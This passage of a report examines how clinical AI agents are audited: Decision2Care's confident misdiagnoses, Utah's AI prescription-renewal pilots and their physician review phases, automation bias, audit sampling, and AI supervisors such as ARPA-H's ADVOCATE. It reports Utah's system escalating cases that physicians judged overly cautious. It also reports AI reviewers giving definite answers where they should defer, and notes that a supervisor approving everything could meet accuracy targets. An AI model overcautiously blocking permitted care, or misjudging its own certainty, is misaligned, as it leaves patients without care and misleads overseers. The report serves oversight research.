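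The agent's confidence fell as well. After each work-up, the controller prompted the model to estimate the probability that its diagnosis was right. With complete records, about half of the diagnoses reached 0.70, the level above which the researchers would not have sent a case to a clinician. This share fell to 35% without the history and to 4% with the false normal results, and about one in six of the diagnoses in that 4% was wrong.

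### The four confident errors

In the run that the researchers examined most closely, 269 of the 546 diagnoses reached a confidence of 0.70, and 265 of those were correct. The other four were the most dangerous errors, because no clinician would have reviewed them. All four involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas.

For each of the four errors, Bao and colleagues searched the stored states for the point where the agent's confidence had risen. In every case it jumped at a single imaging report, from between 0.23 and 0.47 to between 0.72 and 0.85. When they removed that report and repeated the diagnosis, the agent got three of the four cases right.

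The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones, but the agent diagnosed acute cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The record showed that the agent had never ordered pancreatic enzyme tests. It also contained a misleading ultrasound report, which described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis". When the researchers added the patient's result for lipase, a pancreatic enzyme, to the chart, the diagnosis stayed the same, but confidence fell to 0.62, low enough to send the case to a clinician.

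Another of the four may not be an error in the ordinary sense. A CT scan taken the day after gallbladder surgery showed bleeding in the abdomen, and the agent coded the bleeding. The researchers counted this as wrong because the hospital had recorded the gallbladder inflammation that led to the operation. The whole study used recorded diagnoses as its standard, and these may be incomplete or reflect facts that emerged later.

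This is the closest published example of an agent's record supporting the kind of review done at a morbidity and mortality conference. But it is easier to trace an error to one report than to know in advance that the report is misleading. The researchers already knew that the four diagnoses were wrong when they looked for the report that had raised confidence most. Confident diagnoses that are correct also have a point at which confidence rose most, so the largest rise does not by itself identify a misleading report. Having the agent ignore imaging would not solve the problem either, because removing the CT reports from all the patients who had them would have reduced the number of correct diagnoses by a net 74, calculated from the published figures.

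### What clinicians found when they reviewed its predictions

Bao and colleagues asked three intensive care clinicians to review the agent's predictions of death in 72 cases, but not its diagnostic work-ups. This gave 216 reviews. To make each prediction, the agent chose which records to read and then estimated the risk of death. Each clinician first made a prediction from all the available records, then examined the agent's path and prediction without knowing the patient's outcome.

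In 196 reviews (91%), the clinician found that the agent had read every essential record, although it had typically read only about half of the records. In 182 reviews (84%), the clinician rated the prediction "defensible, I would differ" or better.

The researchers deliberately included many wrong predictions. The agent was wrong about death within 90 days in 33 of the 72 cases, so 99 of the reviews concerned a wrong prediction. Only 34 reviews rated a prediction as less than defensible. Even if all 34 concerned wrong predictions, the clinicians rated a wrong prediction as defensible or better in at least 65 of the 99 reviews.

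This shows that a clear record of every step may not help a reviewer recognize a wrong result while the outcome is still unknown. The three clinicians did not necessarily review carelessly, since a patient with a low risk may still die, and in 20 of the 33 cases at least two of them had made a wrong prediction themselves.

The whole study was retrospective. No patient received care based on the agent's decisions, and no physician used its record to approve or reject an order. Bao and colleagues call for prospective studies of how clinicians would use it.

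### What a changed output explains

When the chest CT report raises the probability of a clot from 0.45 to 0.96, a reviewer knows that the report changed the output, but the record doesn't show why the report had such a large effect. A decision model is as opaque internally as a language model, and it produces no explanation of its output.

In the pancreatitis case, Bao and colleagues write that the agent took the words "compatible with acute cholecystitis" as the diagnosis. That is plausible, but they removed the whole report rather than just those words, and this was the one case in which removing the report did not produce the right answer. They could test their explanation by replacing the phrase with a more cautious one and leaving the rest of the report unchanged. If the agent's confidence fell, the wording would have mattered, although a reviewer still wouldn't know how the model had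 processed it.

The researchers obtained the probabilities for competing diagnoses by asking the model an extra question at each saved state. These probabilities indicate what the model would have answered at that point, but the controller did not use the answers, so they do not record what led the agent to order the next test. For that, a reviewer has to look at the probabilities of the available actions.

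A probability of 0.96 means that the diagnosis is right 96% of the time only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Bao and colleagues tested whether higher confidence went with fewer errors, but not whether the percentages were accurate. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that none of the decision models it tested had a practical advantage in calibration over GPT-6 Sol, a general language model, and concluded that the decision models' probabilities need to be validated for each clinical task.

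A fixed list of options makes the record easy to read and prevents Decision2Care from ordering a test that does not exist, but it also prevents the agent from choosing a sensible step that its designers left out. In the warfarin case, the best action was to ask the outside clinic or the pharmacy about other prescriptions. If the list did not include this, the agent could not have chosen it, and reviewers could not tell from the stored probabilities that an option was missing.

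Bao and colleagues propose a stronger test than removing evidence after an error. Before a trial, clinicians could specify how a particular finding should change a decision, then check whether it does. For example, they could specify that adding warfarin to the medication list should rule out a particular antibiotic. An agent that passed many such tests would behave as if it followed the medical reason, which may be all a hospital needs for safety.

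### What re-running requires

To repeat a decision fairly, an investigator needs the same model, the same inputs and some control over chance variation.

When the software re-runs the agent, it must supply the stored results that the agent originally received, because the patient's chart will have changed. After the bleed, somebody will have added warfarin to the woman's record. If the agent searched the current chart, it would find the drug and might avoid the antibiotic, and the hospital could wrongly conclude that the original order had been a fluke.

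A stored trail is no longer enough if changing the input leads the agent to request something new, such as a scan that it did not order before or that nobody ever performed. Bao and colleagues had the patients' complete hospital records, yet only 72% of the CT scans, 63% of the ultrasounds and 15% of the MRI scans that Decision2Care requested were on file. Repeating a single decision is therefore much easier than repeating a whole work-up with different evidence.

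A model's answers can vary by chance even when nothing else changes. A hospital that runs the model itself can remove most of this variation, as Xu and colleagues did in their experiments, but it has less control over hosted models, which run on the supplier's computers. Neither Jev nor the hosted language models gave identical answers to repeated requests. When Bao and colleagues repeated the treatment questions with unchanged inputs, 73 of 3,875 positive decisions (1.9%) fell below the 0.50 threshold, which would have reversed them. Small differences can add up over a whole work-up. Decision2Care's accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 87.0% across five runs, but it gave the same diagnosis in all five for only 451 of the 546 patients.

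The model version has to stay fixed too. Jev 1.14.0 was correct in 85.6% of cases, compared with 86.5% for version 1.13.0. That difference could be due to chance, but two versions with the same average accuracy can still disagree about the patient under investigation. The version is also easy to lose track of. *Structured Clinical Memory as Context for Probabilistic Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev on 30 invented cases, but its result file does not record which revision produced the answers.

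A hospital can usually change the input to a hosted model and send it again, at least until the supplier withdraws that version. It usually can't alter the model's hidden reasoning, and Somov and colleagues used open models because most closed ones don't allow this kind of experiment. A hospital that runs an open model can keep an exact copy for as long as it needs one. Decision2Care also worked with two open models on a single small computer, with overall accuracies of 85.9% and 87.2%. But they can't replace Jev in an investigation, because repeating a case on a different model doesn't test the one that made the decision. Jev identified 92% of the lung clots, while the other two identified 87% and 71%.

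If these conditions were met, the hospital could answer one of the questions from the warfarin conference. The hypothetical numbers below show how often the agent might propose the antibiotic in 20 runs with the stored inputs and in 20 runs with warfarin added to the list.

| Medication list | If the agent uses the list | If it proposes the drug to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| As stored, without warfarin | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
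| With warfarin added | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the first pattern, adding warfarin to the list lowers the rate by 95 percentage points, so a complete list would probably have prevented the order. In the second, it lowers the rate by only 5 points, so the hospital would have to fix or replace the agent.

The hospital could also leave warfarin off the list and add a note that outside prescriptions are missing. If the agent then asked about other medicines or passed the case to a physician, the hospital would have found a safeguard that works even when nobody knows which drug is missing.

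## Review by clinicians, hospitals and outside bodies

An audit trail, even one that investigators can re-run, protects patients only if someone reviews it. A clinician can review an agent's proposal before it affects the patient, a hospital or supplier can routinely check a sample of finished cases, and investigators can examine a single case after an injury. The table shows what each kind of review would involve in the warfarin case.

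| When | Reviewer | What they see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Treating physician | The proposal, the agent's explanation and the patient | This patient's treatment |
| Weeks or months later | Hospital quality team, AI committee or supplier | A sample of trails, perhaps with outcomes | The agent's settings and instructions, or whether it stays in use |
| After the bleed | Hospital investigators, regulators or outside auditors | One full trail, the outcome and interviews | Procedures, contracts or permission to operate |

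### Approval before the action

The treating physician is the only reviewer who can prevent the harm, but usually has the least time. In the sample trail, the physician accepted the antibiotic after 22 seconds. The physician could also have asked the woman what medicines she took, which a reviewer reading the log months later cannot do.

Utah's prescription pilot has the best-documented arrangement for human approval of an agent's decisions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes how a renewal works. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with Surescripts data and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies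 and recent illness, and either recommends the renewal or escalates it.

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, escalated cases each quarter, and the whole system once a year |

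In the first two phases, the physicians judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the medication history was accurate, whether the check for drug interactions worked, and how well the agent assessed symptoms and reasoned about them. Under the agreement, the system will also log every decision point for later review. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

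Published accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, not the first 250 patients. The difference is large because the pilot covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients renewing one drug each would provide an average of only 1.3 cases per drug. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review them all. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes a commentary by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, whose figures match the agreement.

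The agreement names what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no score it must reach before starting the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter to the state's medical licensing board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), says only that the system must show "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can begin. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one.

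### What Utah's reviewers found

The five-month results can be expressed as the number of cases in every 100 requests. The figures below are calculated from the published percentages.

| AI's decision | Physician's judgment | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Appropriate | 65.5 |
| Renew | More information needed | 6.5 |
| Escalate to a physician | Appropriate | 19.3 |
| Escalate to a physician | Overly cautious | 8.7 |

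Phase-one review mattered most in the 6.5 cases, because under phase-two rules those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy before any physician asked for more information.

A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physician approved about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. Getting second opinions only on disputed cases can raise the approval rate but cannot lower it. If the second physician had also reviewed the undisputed renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of all recommended renewals.

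The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This level of agreement is a reasonable standard for decisions on which competent physicians differ, but it doesn't rule out errors that all the reviewers would miss, such as a medicine left out of the information the AI had gathered.

The state also had the disagreements scored for risk. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the scores ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These scores, too, cover only errors that a reviewer noticed.

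The results may not apply to later versions of the software. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found 31% of the escalations overly cautious. The state's AI office, quoted by TechTarget, welcomed the overcaution and said it was not rushing to reduce it. In the same article, Mello warns that after an organization adopts an AI system, the supplier may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than the system faced at first. The agreement does not restart the count of 250 patients after such a change.

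### Whether an explanation helps clinicians catch errors

Approval protects patients only if clinicians reject bad proposals. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes them less likely to do so. An explanation might help by giving the clinician something to check, but it might also make a wrong proposal more convincing.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reported early experiments outside medicine in which people worked with an AI system on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

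Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations on clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases the clinicians also saw an AI model's predictions, either alone or with a chest X-ray that highlighted the supposedly important areas as an explanation.

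The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and the X-ray highlights meant to explain its predictions marked areas unrelated to pneumonia. A clinician who examined these highlights could have seen that something was wrong.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 73.0% |
| Normal model, no explanation | 75.9% |
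| Normal model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no explanation | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | about 64% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding explanations recovered about 2 of those points, which could be due to chance. The explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased predictions, though they also did not make clinicians noticeably more gullible, an effect that the work of Bansal and colleagues might have led one to expect. However, these explanations were highlighted images, which are hard to interpret, whereas a sentence about a medication list is easier to compare with the chart.

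*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed training in the use of AI. Each physician worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, which they could ignore. One randomly assigned group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

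The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 14 points. Training in AI therefore did not prevent the physicians from following bad advice. The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because no group received the same wrong diagnoses without supporting text.

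Neither trial tested the kind of error in the warfarin case. The biased X-ray models and the altered ChatGPT advice gave wrong answers to clinicians who had the relevant facts in front of them. The warfarin agent's answer was reasonable given the incomplete facts it had, so even a physician who checked its logic carefully might have approved the order. Similarly, clinicians who reviewed Decision2Care's predictions rated many of the wrong ones as defensible.

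A useful experiment for hospitals would give physicians the same faulty proposal in several forms: alone, with the agent's reasoning text, and with a line listing the records the agent had not searched. It would measure how often physicians rejected the proposal or asked another question, and how long they took. It should also include correct proposals, because a warning is of little use if it makes physicians reject everything.

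### Routine checks by hospitals and suppliers

A hospital quality team that samples finished cases cannot stop the orders it reviews, but it can find errors that recur across many patients. It can narrow the agent's tasks, have the supplier change the instructions, or turn the agent off. The supplier may be able to compare cases from many hospitals, but it has a commercial interest in a favorable result.

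*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes a study at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, that shows what a serious sample requires. Unlike the agents in Utah, Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician. It runs in the background during a visit and reads what the clinician enters in the record. It displays green if it finds no concern, yellow for a possible problem and red for a serious one. The clinician has to look at a red warning but still makes the decision.

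The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. More than 100 physicians rated the records of over 5,000 randomly selected visits for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the two groups.

This evidence is much stronger than an agreement rate because the study had a comparison group and physicians rated the care in both groups. However, OpenAI helped conduct the study, and the physicians could judge only what was in the record.

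Penda also used routine data to change how clinicians worked. When the tool was first installed, they often finished visits with a red warning unresolved. The clinics tracked how often this happened and had colleagues coach those who ignored warnings, and the rate fell.

Surveys suggest that many American hospitals check their AI models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had evaluated them for bias. About 40% of all the hospitals therefore used predictive models and had tested their accuracy locally.

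A later federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, found more activity. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 79% of those said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. But these figures are self-reported, and a hospital that checked its models once a year could give the same answer as one that monitored them continuously. Both surveys mainly covered models that predict risks, such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital, so they don't show how many hospitals read the audit trails of agents that propose treatment.

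Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose numerical triggers for such monitoring. One is the Population Stability Index, which measures how far the patients in current use differ from those in an earlier period. For each category of patient, let e be its earlier share and a its current share:

PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

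Suppose that 20% of patients were over 75 when the hospital introduced the model and 35% are now. The index is then about 0.11. Al-Horani and Tadesse would have the hospital investigate if the index exceeds 0.1 and retrain the model if it exceeds 0.2. They would also require a review if a standard measure of how well the model separates high-risk from low-risk patients fell by more than 5%. They say hospitals should adjust the thresholds to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

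These triggers detect change, so they would help little if an agent had been wrong from the start. In the warfarin case, the index could stay at zero for years while patients kept receiving the wrong antibiotic.

### How many cases to review

The clinicians who reviewed Decision2Care's predictions took about 1.2 minutes per case. At that pace, reviewing 500 cases takes 10 hours. That is manageable for a quality team each month, but detecting rare errors requires larger samples.

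If an error occurs in a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an error occurs once in 1,000 cases, a hospital's sample of 250 has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.999^250) of including at least one. If the sample contains no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, using a 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same bound.

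| Cases reviewed | Time at 1.2 minutes each | Chance of including an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases | Upper bound on the error rate if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 10% | 3.0% |
| 250 | 5 hours | 22% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 10 hours | 39% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 20 hours | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 60 hours | 95% | 0.1% |

In Utah, 250 patients are therefore enough to expose a common fault but not a rare one. In phase two, physicians have a 63% chance of encountering the rare error if they review all 1,000 patients, as the agreement requires, but a 10% chance if they review 10% of them, as they do according to the other account.

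Phase three would protect individual patients even less. If the system renewed 2,000 prescriptions in a month and two were dangerous, a random 10% sample would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample would have about a 10% chance. By the time a physician saw a dangerous renewal, the patient might have been taking the drug for weeks.

The table also assumes that reviewers recognize every error in the cases they review. If they recognize only half, the chance of detecting the rare error in 250 cases falls from 22% to 12%, and finding no errors is compatible with an error rate of 2.4%. Reviewers who see only the agent's trail may recognize almost no errors like the missing warfarin. Reviewing a larger sample would then take more hours without making the agent much safer.

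### Random and risk-based samples

A hospital can find more errors in the same time by reviewing the cases most likely to contain them. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a year and makes 20 serious errors. The hospital classes 1,000 of the cases as high-risk, perhaps because the patients take many medicines, and these cases contain 15 of the errors. The quality team has time to review 500 cases.

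| How the team chooses 500 cases | Errors it can expect to include |
|---|---|
| At random from all 10,000 | 1 |
| At random from the 1,000 high-risk cases | 7.5 |
| 400 high-risk cases and 100 others | about 6 |

Reviewing only high-risk cases finds the most errors, but the team learns nothing about the other 9,000 and can't apply the error rate from those cases to the whole hospital. The mixed sample finds nearly as many errors and also checks some cases that everyone assumes are safe. To estimate an overall rate, the team has to weight each group by its share of all cases, and 100 cases would give only a rough estimate for the larger group.

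Risk-based sampling works only if the hospital knows where the risk is. A rule that selected patients on blood thinners would have missed the woman in the warfarin case, because her hospital record didn't list any. A better rule would select orders that followed a medication search limited to the hospital's own prescriptions. The provenance entry in the sample trail records this limit.

Checking those patients' pharmacy records would take more than 1.2 minutes per patient, but reviewers might learn more about this danger from 50 such checks than from 500 readings of the agent's own audit trail.

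Utah's pilots mostly reduce review as more patients are treated, rather than according to the danger of each drug. Doctronic's list of permitted drugs includes vitamin D as well as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners. Its agreement calls for extra attention to escalated cases but doesn't require physicians to sample a larger share of renewals for the more dangerous drugs in phase three. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, August AI's newer refill pilot groups its roughly 148 drugs by risk and starts with the safer ones.

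The acne pilot from Nolla Health has a smaller initial check. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 400 afterwards on a weekly basis, and then check at least 10% each month. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3%. That rate may be acceptable for eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling, but it would not be acceptable for a blood thinner.

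### Reports to the state and outside evaluation

In Utah, the AI office is the main outside reviewer during normal operation. Doctronic must send it a monthly report with the number of renewals its system accepted and denied, the rates at which physicians agreed, user complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases. The company must also share its performance results with the medical licensing board.

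The office can demand fuller reports or end the agreement at any time. After about three months it had received two monthly reports, which it considered substantially in line with the contract. It had also reviewed a report by outside testers who had tried to misuse the system and found potential weaknesses, but it concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

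Monthly figures and excerpts are enough to follow trends, but they limit what the office can discover. If the company's physicians miss an error, the report will count the case as one where they agreed with the AI. The office is more likely to find the error in the excerpts, if the company chooses them at random and includes enough of the record to check. The agreement doesn't specify how many excerpts the company must send.

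According to the state's slides, Utah's changes to the Doctronic pilot since then include third-party validation of the reported data and better links to patients' health records. In October the state also announced a network of outside evaluators for its clinical pilots. The evaluators will learn more if they can obtain records from pharmacies and patients' own doctors as well as from the companies.

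Physicians' organizations have had some influence but no veto. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. The state refused the board's request for a halt because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and it reminded the board that its role was advisory. But it invited the board to examine the pilot's data, and the two later formed a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to preserve physician oversight.

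Afterward, the state removed one drug from Doctronic's list, according to its own slides, or two, according to HealthDay. Nolla met the board before its pilot was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. The companies behind the other two new pilots need the state's written approval before they can reduce human oversight.

### Review after an event

When an injury is already known, investigators know where to look. In the warfarin case, they can start with the medication search, then interview the physician and ask the outside clinic for its records. But hindsight can make the omission look more obvious than it was, so they also need to establish what the physician saw on the screen.

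Before an injury can be reviewed, someone has to connect it with the AI system. Doctronic must tell the state about any complaint it learns of and any harm it learns a renewal has caused. But a patient who becomes ill may go to an emergency department whose staff don't know that an AI system renewed the prescription. The state has said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none occurred.

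Patients may also have little to show the emergency staff, because the agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from a telehealth rule that would have required it to create a medical record that each patient could access. Privacy law may still let patients request the data the company holds.

Al-Horani and Tadesse note that no US federal law requires independent audits of clinical AI. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's pilot. For now, only the state, the company and anyone who brings a claim are left to investigate a harmful renewal. The agreement preserves injured patients' right to seek legal remedies, and a lawsuit might be the first time anyone outside the company reads the complete audit trail.

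## Review by other AI systems

Reading 10,000 audit trails would take 200 hours at the pace of the clinicians who reviewed Decision2Care's predictions, and most of the trails would contain nothing wrong. Researchers and government agencies therefore propose that a second AI system read every trail and pass only the doubtful ones to people. Healthcare Dive reports that Haider Warraich, a cardiologist who manages an American government program on clinical agents, told a conference that a system relying fully on human oversight probably could not scale, but that having no human oversight would be unacceptable.

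An AI reviewer can grade a trail against a rubric, a written list of what the agent should and should not have done. It can also decide which cases to escalate to a person, or identify the step where a failed case went wrong. Researchers have tested all three tasks, but mostly outside medicine.

### Auditing hospital records

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can audit patients' records. Clinicians helped develop 25 audit questions, and each was applied to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from one academic medical center. Although the systems audited care given by people rather than another agent's trail, they had to find the relevant evidence, apply a standard and recognize when the question can't be answered from the record, as an AI reviewer of trails would.

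One question is whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The evidence is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Suppose a patient's usual value is 1.0 milligrams per deciliter. A value of 1.4 after the scan means "yes", because a rise of 0.3 is enough. Two values of 1.1 mean "no". A single value of 1.1 means "indeterminate: lack of data", because the peak may have come later. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the answer is "indeterminate: medically ambiguous", because creatinine no longer reflects how well the patient's own kidneys work.

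The systems could access the records only through tools that covered one patient at a time, with separate searches for notes, laboratory results, medicines and other data. They could also run calculations and search a shared library of guidelines. The software logged every search, and each verdict had to cite its evidence. An AI judge, GPT-5.5, then compared each report with the log and a rubric written by clinicians. The rubric prohibited shortcuts such as treating the time a doctor ordered a test as the time the test was done.

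The table shows four of the sixteen systems. The second column of figures counts a verdict only if it was correct and the system took no prohibited shortcut.

| System | Correct | Correct without a shortcut | Gave a definite answer when it should have deferred | Deferred when the record settled the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
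| GLM-5.2 | 73.6% | 64.8% | 42.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 21.3% | 11.2% |

Later models may do better, but even the best of these was wrong in almost a quarter of cases. All sixteen were more likely to give a definite answer when they should have deferred than to defer when the record was clear, which is dangerous in a reviewer. In the warfarin case, the hospital's list excluded outside prescriptions, so the right verdict on whether the antibiotic was safe with the woman's other medicines was "lack of data".

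The averages also hide large differences between questions. The systems averaged 91.7% on whether end-of-life care matched the patient's goals, but 37.1% on a pneumonia severity score. Fourteen of the sixteen had or tied for the best result on at least one question. A hospital would therefore have to test an AI reviewer on the kind of error it wants to catch.

Hospitals could have the AI reviewer escalate verdicts in which it has little confidence. *READY or Not* (2026), which uses CliniCARE-Bench as its running example, notes that the decision to accept or escalate is made after the audit is complete, so a hospital could compare several escalation rules on the same stored audits. But such a rule works only if the reviewer's confidence tracks its accuracy. Confidence and accuracy differed by about 5 percentage points on average for Claude Sonnet 5 and by about 25 for the Gemini systems.

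### Finding the faulty step

None of the benchmarks described here for locating a faulty step is medical. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced one of the first, Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best result was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent but only 14.2% for naming the step. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal et al., 2025), people annotated the errors in 148 long traces. The best model at finding them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

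Newer methods do better. *FALAT* (2026) describes a search that follows the dependencies between steps instead of having a model judge the whole log at once. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps in the log of a failed run by their wording.

| Method | Logs | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Best method of Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 14.2% |
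| *FALAT* | Short, automatically generated | 46.0% |
| *FALAT* | Longer, hand-crafted | 29.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Planted errors | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | 27.1% |

The 90.9% is weak evidence of how well the program would work in a hospital. The logs with planted errors averaged about 6 entries and those with natural errors about 27, calculated from the published totals, so the program had far fewer entries to choose from when the error was planted. Planting an error can also leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the planted-error benchmark, the agent wrote no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. The natural failures are closer to clinical work, since a *PhysicianBench* task also takes 27 tool calls on average.

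More capable models have not solved the problem. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that closed commercial models did only modestly better than much smaller open-weight ones on the longer Who&When logs. In *CatchBench* (2026), a frontier model scored highest at locating faults, but the test used 126 logs, and the model's lead over the other AI judges was within the margin of error.

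As in Mahale's simulation, the answer also depends on how the faulty step is defined. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the source of the natural failures in the table, defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. By that definition, a reviewer that named the medication search in the warfarin case would be wrong, even though the search is what the hospital most needs to fix. Investigators should treat a step named by an AI reviewer as a place to start looking.

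### ARPA-H's supervisory agent

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research for the US government, wants to use an AI reviewer in clinics. Warraich's program there, ADVOCATE, is developing an agent that will care for people with heart failure between visits and change some of their prescriptions. A second agent will monitor the first.

ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), says the supervisor will examine what patients tell the heart agent and what the agent produces in response. It will assess the accuracy of the output, the urgency of the patient's condition, the agent's uncertainty, and the risks of acting and of not acting, then either let the output proceed or send it to a clinician. If the heart agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor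 can stop it and switch it to a safe mode. The supervisor will also keep audit logs of all the heart agent's activities.

ARPA-H wants to move beyond the current practice of having clinicians approve an AI system's output before it affects a patient. The agency tells applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that it prefers more automation for both agents. Clinicians would still handle the cases that the supervisor sends them, which is consistent with Warraich's view that some human oversight is necessary, but patients' safety would depend on which cases the supervisor selects.

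The call requires the supervisor to judge the heart agent's accuracy correctly more than 85% of the time in the first phase and more than 95% in the second, when it must also respond in under a second. These targets are less demanding than they seem if they measure simple agreement. The heart agent's serious error rate must be below 3% by the second phase, so a supervisor that approved every output would correctly judge whether it contained a serious error more than 97% of the time, without catching any. The independent evaluators will need to report missed errors and false alarms separately.

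ARPA-H has awarded the contracts. Stanford University will build the supervisor in three stages: a filter for unusual cases, a set of fixed rules, and an agent that investigates in depth and gives a reason for each finding. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the program independently. Under the original timetable, the first evaluation, using synthetic patients, starts after nine months, and trials comparing the heart agent with usual care start after two years. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Warraich calls the supervisor the harder of the two agents to build.

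### The argument for AI review

The case for AI review can be set out as follows.

1. Clinical agents will produce more trails than clinicians can read in time to prevent harm.
2. An AI system can read all of them quickly and at an acceptable cost.
3. It will recognize most serious errors and raise few enough false alarms for clinicians to check every case it flags.
4. Hospitals should therefore have AI systems read every trail and let clinicians concentrate on the flagged cases.

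The first premise is plausible, since Utah's pilots already include plans to replace full review with sampling. CliniCARE-Bench partly supports the second. An audit by GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 on average, so 10,000 would cost about $15,000, and each audit involved investigating a patient's chart rather than just reading a trail.

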